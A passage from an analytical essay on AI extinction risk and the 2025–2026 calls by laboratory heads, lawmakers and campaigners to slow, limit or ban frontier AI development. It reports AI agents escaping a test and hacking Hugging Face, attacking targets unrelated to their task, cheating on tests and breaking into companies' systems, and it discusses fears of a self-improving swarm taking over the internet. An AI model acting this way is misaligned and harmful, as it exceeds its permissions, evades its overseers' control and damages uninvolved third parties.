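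AI researchers in general are less worried than that list suggests, but many take the danger seriously. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10 percent or more. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, so these figures are rough.

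The worry has also spread well beyond people who study AI. In a September 2026 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), told the leaders of the US Senate that the most advanced systems posed "plausibly existential" risks. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which was founded to address superintelligence, also signed the letter. In 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy could not count on even mainstream academics to take superintelligence seriously.

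People who agree that AI could cause extinction still disagree widely about the odds. Yampolskiy thinks extinction is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Working at a careful laboratory is reasonable under Amodei's estimate, but under Yampolskiy's the only reasonable course is to try to close it. The agreement since 2023 therefore covers only the weakest form of Joy's diagnosis, that the danger is real and large enough to plan for.

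### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

The companies accepted slowing down much later. Axios (2025) reported that in May 2025 Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-center company CoreWeave pressed senators for minimal regulation. Two years earlier, Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI. Tampa Free Press' *US Warned* quoted the executives' call for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Altman's reason was competition with China.

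More than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement on 28 July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case this ever became necessary. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Several weeks of bad news followed. OpenAI had revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 3 September, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies. Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone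 by the end of the decade.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Gulf News reported the replies in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, wrote "Dario is right". Altman, who had not signed it, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis also backed the general direction.

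Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This is an early and partial form of the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965 and that Barrat made central to his first book. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which, Amodei pointed out, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers.

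Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. That is accurate, but Amodei asked for less than the words suggest. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he expected progress to go on seeming fast. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work.
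2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarizes Amodei's ranking of possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, because each country would keep its deterrent. Gubrud had proposed verified limits on automated arsenals for a similar reason in 1997.

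Amodei wrote that the idea of a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a lot from current models about how to build AI well, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

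This argument works well for laboratory research but poorly for everything else. The pause letter proposed using the time to, among other things, develop safety protocols with outside audits and set up new regulators. Amodei now wants outside audits and a qualified agency too. Negotiations with China will take years, and they could have begun in 2023 whatever the state of the models then. Joy and Gubrud both argued that countries should agree on limits before a race starts.

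### What did the companies ask for on 30 November?

The same leaders spoke again on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an account of that day, said the companies were begging to be slowed down or stopped. But the leaders made no joint request, and only Amodei gave Congress a detailed outline for a law.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) bases its outline on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the model. The government could block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

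The most unusual part is the speed limit, under which a company that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AIs from building their own successors, one after another, while people no longer understand what is happening. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should let it.

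Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mainly addressed the other laboratories. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it imperative to continue building smarter AI but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to what Vinge and Yampolskiy had argued about confinement, and it goes further than the usual industry view that alignment would solve the problem.

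OpenAI suggested tracking progress toward the limits with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and if that chance improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

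Perplexity would be a convenient standard because laboratories already use it, but it is an awkward way to compare AI with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time, which were far from superintelligent. Developers can also use later training to make a model much better at writing software or working in a team, the abilities that made the attack on Hugging Face possible, without improving its predictions much.

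OpenAI also left out the details needed to enforce a limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. They said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, Downes (2026) called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh a judgment of the principle, but it is correct for now because nobody can break a limit that has not been specified. OpenAI has also asked governments for "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop.

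Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact requiring that humans always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that there was no way forward without regulation.

Some people inside the laboratories do not share the aim of permanent human control. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions a reported consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected this idea. It resembles the slow surrender of decisions to machines that frightened Joy when he read about it in Kurzweil's book, except that these employees expect it to go well.

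### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Inspection, which Joy, Hughes and Barrat all wanted in some form, is the early remedy the companies have accepted most fully. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, with desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei modelled this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House recommended similar steps for the whole industry in an accord the laboratories signed on 29 September.

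These evaluators intrude on far fewer people than Joy's worldwide inspections would have, but they also have less power than his inspectors would have had. They can report that a company has broken its promises, but under a voluntary arrangement they cannot make it stop. The organizations that signed ARI's letter therefore asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards.

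### Prohibition, and the case of Geoffrey Hinton

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, about three times as many as signed the pause letter. The heads of the leading laboratories were not among the first signatories.

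The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favored the fast, lightly regulated development of the time. The institute obviously hoped for this result, but a slanted question alone can't explain so wide a margin.

The 2025 statement and OpenAI's November 2026 essay are closer than the reputations of the people behind them suggest. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. Both documents make progress conditional on safety, and neither rules out superintelligence permanently. They differ on what should happen in the meantime. The 2025 signatories want everyone to stop short of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. OpenAI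 wants laboratories to continue until they reach a limit, and then to show that their safeguards are sufficient. If the evidence is unclear, as it probably will be, OpenAI's approach may allow a step that the 2025 statement would forbid.

Hinton is a mainstream scientist who has moved toward supporting restrictions. In spring 2023, he rejected the six-month pause, arguing that the research would happen in China instead. That May, he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which did not commit him to any policy. In October 2025, he signed the call for a prohibition.

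Hinton may still have held his objection about China. The pause letter asked laboratories to stop voluntarily, while the 2025 statement called for a ban without saying which governments should impose it first. By then he also thought countries might cooperate to prevent an AI takeover. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that no country wants one, and he compared the danger to nuclear war, which the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together to avoid at the height of their rivalry. But in an interview the month before, he had said he did not believe people would slow AI down, because companies and countries were competing. The simplest reading is that Hinton changed his mind about the remedy but still doubted that it was feasible, which makes his position much like Barrat's in 2026.

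Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in a headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

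Any ban on superintelligence has to forbid the abilities that lead to it, because lawmakers cannot wait until a superintelligence exists to identify one. Existing systems may already have some of those abilities. If lawmakers ban only a few, they might act too late, but a broad ban would outlaw products that millions of people use. Casar seems to have recognized this, because in November he named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

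Andrea Miotti, the Italian campaigner who founded ControlAI, wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot, as he urged in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan he wrote with three co-authors, proposed preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It too would ban precursors, including AI that improves other AI and systems that can break out of their environment.

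Goertzel and Barrat both thought a shock might have to come first, which Goertzel called a "Sputnik" and Barrat a "chastening accident." The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for their view, since Amodei cited it as a reason for changing his mind. But VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, so a warning that hurts nobody may persuade AI developers but not governments. This supports Miotti's case against waiting, though it also suggests that a ban will be very hard to obtain.

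### The positions that remain marginal

Very few people want a permanent ban on AGI. The group Stop AI does, and Yampolskiy comes close to wanting one for superintelligence. Nearly everyone else who wants a prohibition, including Yudkowsky's institute and the 2025 signatories, has set conditions for ending it. Hardly any of the people who write bills and treaties accept McKibben's argument that people are already intelligent enough.

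Support for halting all AI is rarer still. Barrat nearly demanded a halt in 2026, but even he would let the work resume under inspection.

A halt to the most advanced work, by contrast, is no longer a fringe idea. According to VandeHei and Allen, many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe the companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones entirely. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious about a deal. Under this proposal, if China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

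In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first and that the benefits are great. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also opposes a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he called it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. He preferred pacing in principle but complained that no one knew what it meant, which let supporters promise benefits that would never arrive.

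Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge has the least support of any early position, though the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute would apply it to research on training methods. Scientists outside AI have recently done something much like what he proposed.

Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and microbial predators recognize their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in the journal *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. Some of them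 had worked toward making mirror cells. They thought creating a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade.

A mirror bacterium is the nearest thing in real science to the replicators that Joy feared, and these researchers gave it up before it existed, as he had wanted people to do. But they kept to the narrow relinquishment that Kurzweil preferred, and did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Giving up the bacterium also required little sacrifice, since no company was selling it and no army needed it. The example shows that an argument can persuade scientists to renounce a goal, but it is weak evidence about whether an industry can do the same, and AGI has the largest companies in the world behind it.

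### The case against a slowdown

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that congressional Republicans have followed his lead. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act when the first appeal came out. His administration did set up a voluntary security review for new models in August, sign the laboratories up to the September accord, and agree with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. All of these measures depend on companies' cooperation, and the White House has generally encouraged companies to race because it does not want to lose the American lead over China.

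The argument from competition is serious, and Amodei accepts its premise. He answers that a country gives up little advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that export controls can hold China back meanwhile. That may be enough for a short slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, a slowdown long enough to solve the problem would require an agreement with China. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, doubted that the September agreement was a turning point while other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

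David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can easily afford audits and risk assessments, but that the cost would crush businesses that make many small custom models. His suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, since companies often seek rules that burden their rivals, but it fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Amodei's requirements are for frontier companies and frontier models, so they would spare most of the small businesses Sacks described. The waiting period applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mainly restrain whoever is ahead, and a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose it. The complaint applies better to outside testing, because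 a new laboratory trying to catch up would also have to pay for it. Advocates of regulation also reply that small models can be dangerous, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards, but addressing that danger would mean regulating the businesses Sacks wants to protect.

An older criticism is that talk of superintelligence advertises the product. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument against the pause letter in March 2023. They wrote that fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse distract people from harm that companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media, and that regulators should target the companies. Frightening claims can make a product sound powerful. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's second essay, so investors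 did not treat his warning as bad news. But a motive for exaggeration does not show that the danger is imaginary. In 2023 critics could say that AI had done nothing like what the warnings described. Since then, AI agents have broken into five companies' systems without anyone asking them to.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the danger but distrusts Anthropic's response to it. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this requires Anthropic to race toward superintelligence too, which makes everyone else race harder. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. However, nobody can observe how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic.

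### Words and actions

Besides asking for rules, Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next models from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect the finished models from theft. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, having already moved dozens. When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI suspended its most advanced training for 11 days in September, but only after its containment had failed.

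Lifland estimated how much time such measures would gain. He used a model of how AI speeds up AI research and assumed that the two waiting periods would apply throughout the coming acceleration.

| Measure | Median delay before AI can do all AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
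| 14-day wait, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same method, the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The estimates are very uncertain, since nobody has seen such an acceleration before. The estimated postponement is short because Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the six weeks, so they will have better methods when training starts and will make up most of the lost time.

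Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men can be right, since a company can lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while postponing the danger very little. The size of a company's sacrifice is therefore a poor measure of how much its delay improves safety. Under a general law, even a longer delay would put each company at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would have to wait as well.

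Google DeepMind has a wider gap between its words and its conduct. The day before Hassabis endorsed a pact on human control, the company attributed the leap in its latest Gemini model to AI's help in building AI. Suleyman's remark about regulation did not commit Microsoft to anything.

The newspaper columnist Michael Dobie thought none of the companies had done enough. In *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, Dobie (2026) compared their appeals with Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons, and observed that people who create a threat rarely ask others to stop them. He saw "a certain moral depravity" in admitting that one's work may harm humanity and refusing to stop voluntarily. Amodei argues that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would carry on. That is a fair reason not to withdraw completely, but a weak reason to wait only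 14 days when he thinks the law should require at least 60.

Congress may test whether the companies meant what they said. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill on AI, though Trump could veto it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Agreement is most likely on limiting AI that builds better AI, since Casar wants to ban it and Amodei wants to slow it down. None of the early advocates had proposed that limit, though many of them were afraid because of Good's account of machines designing better machines.
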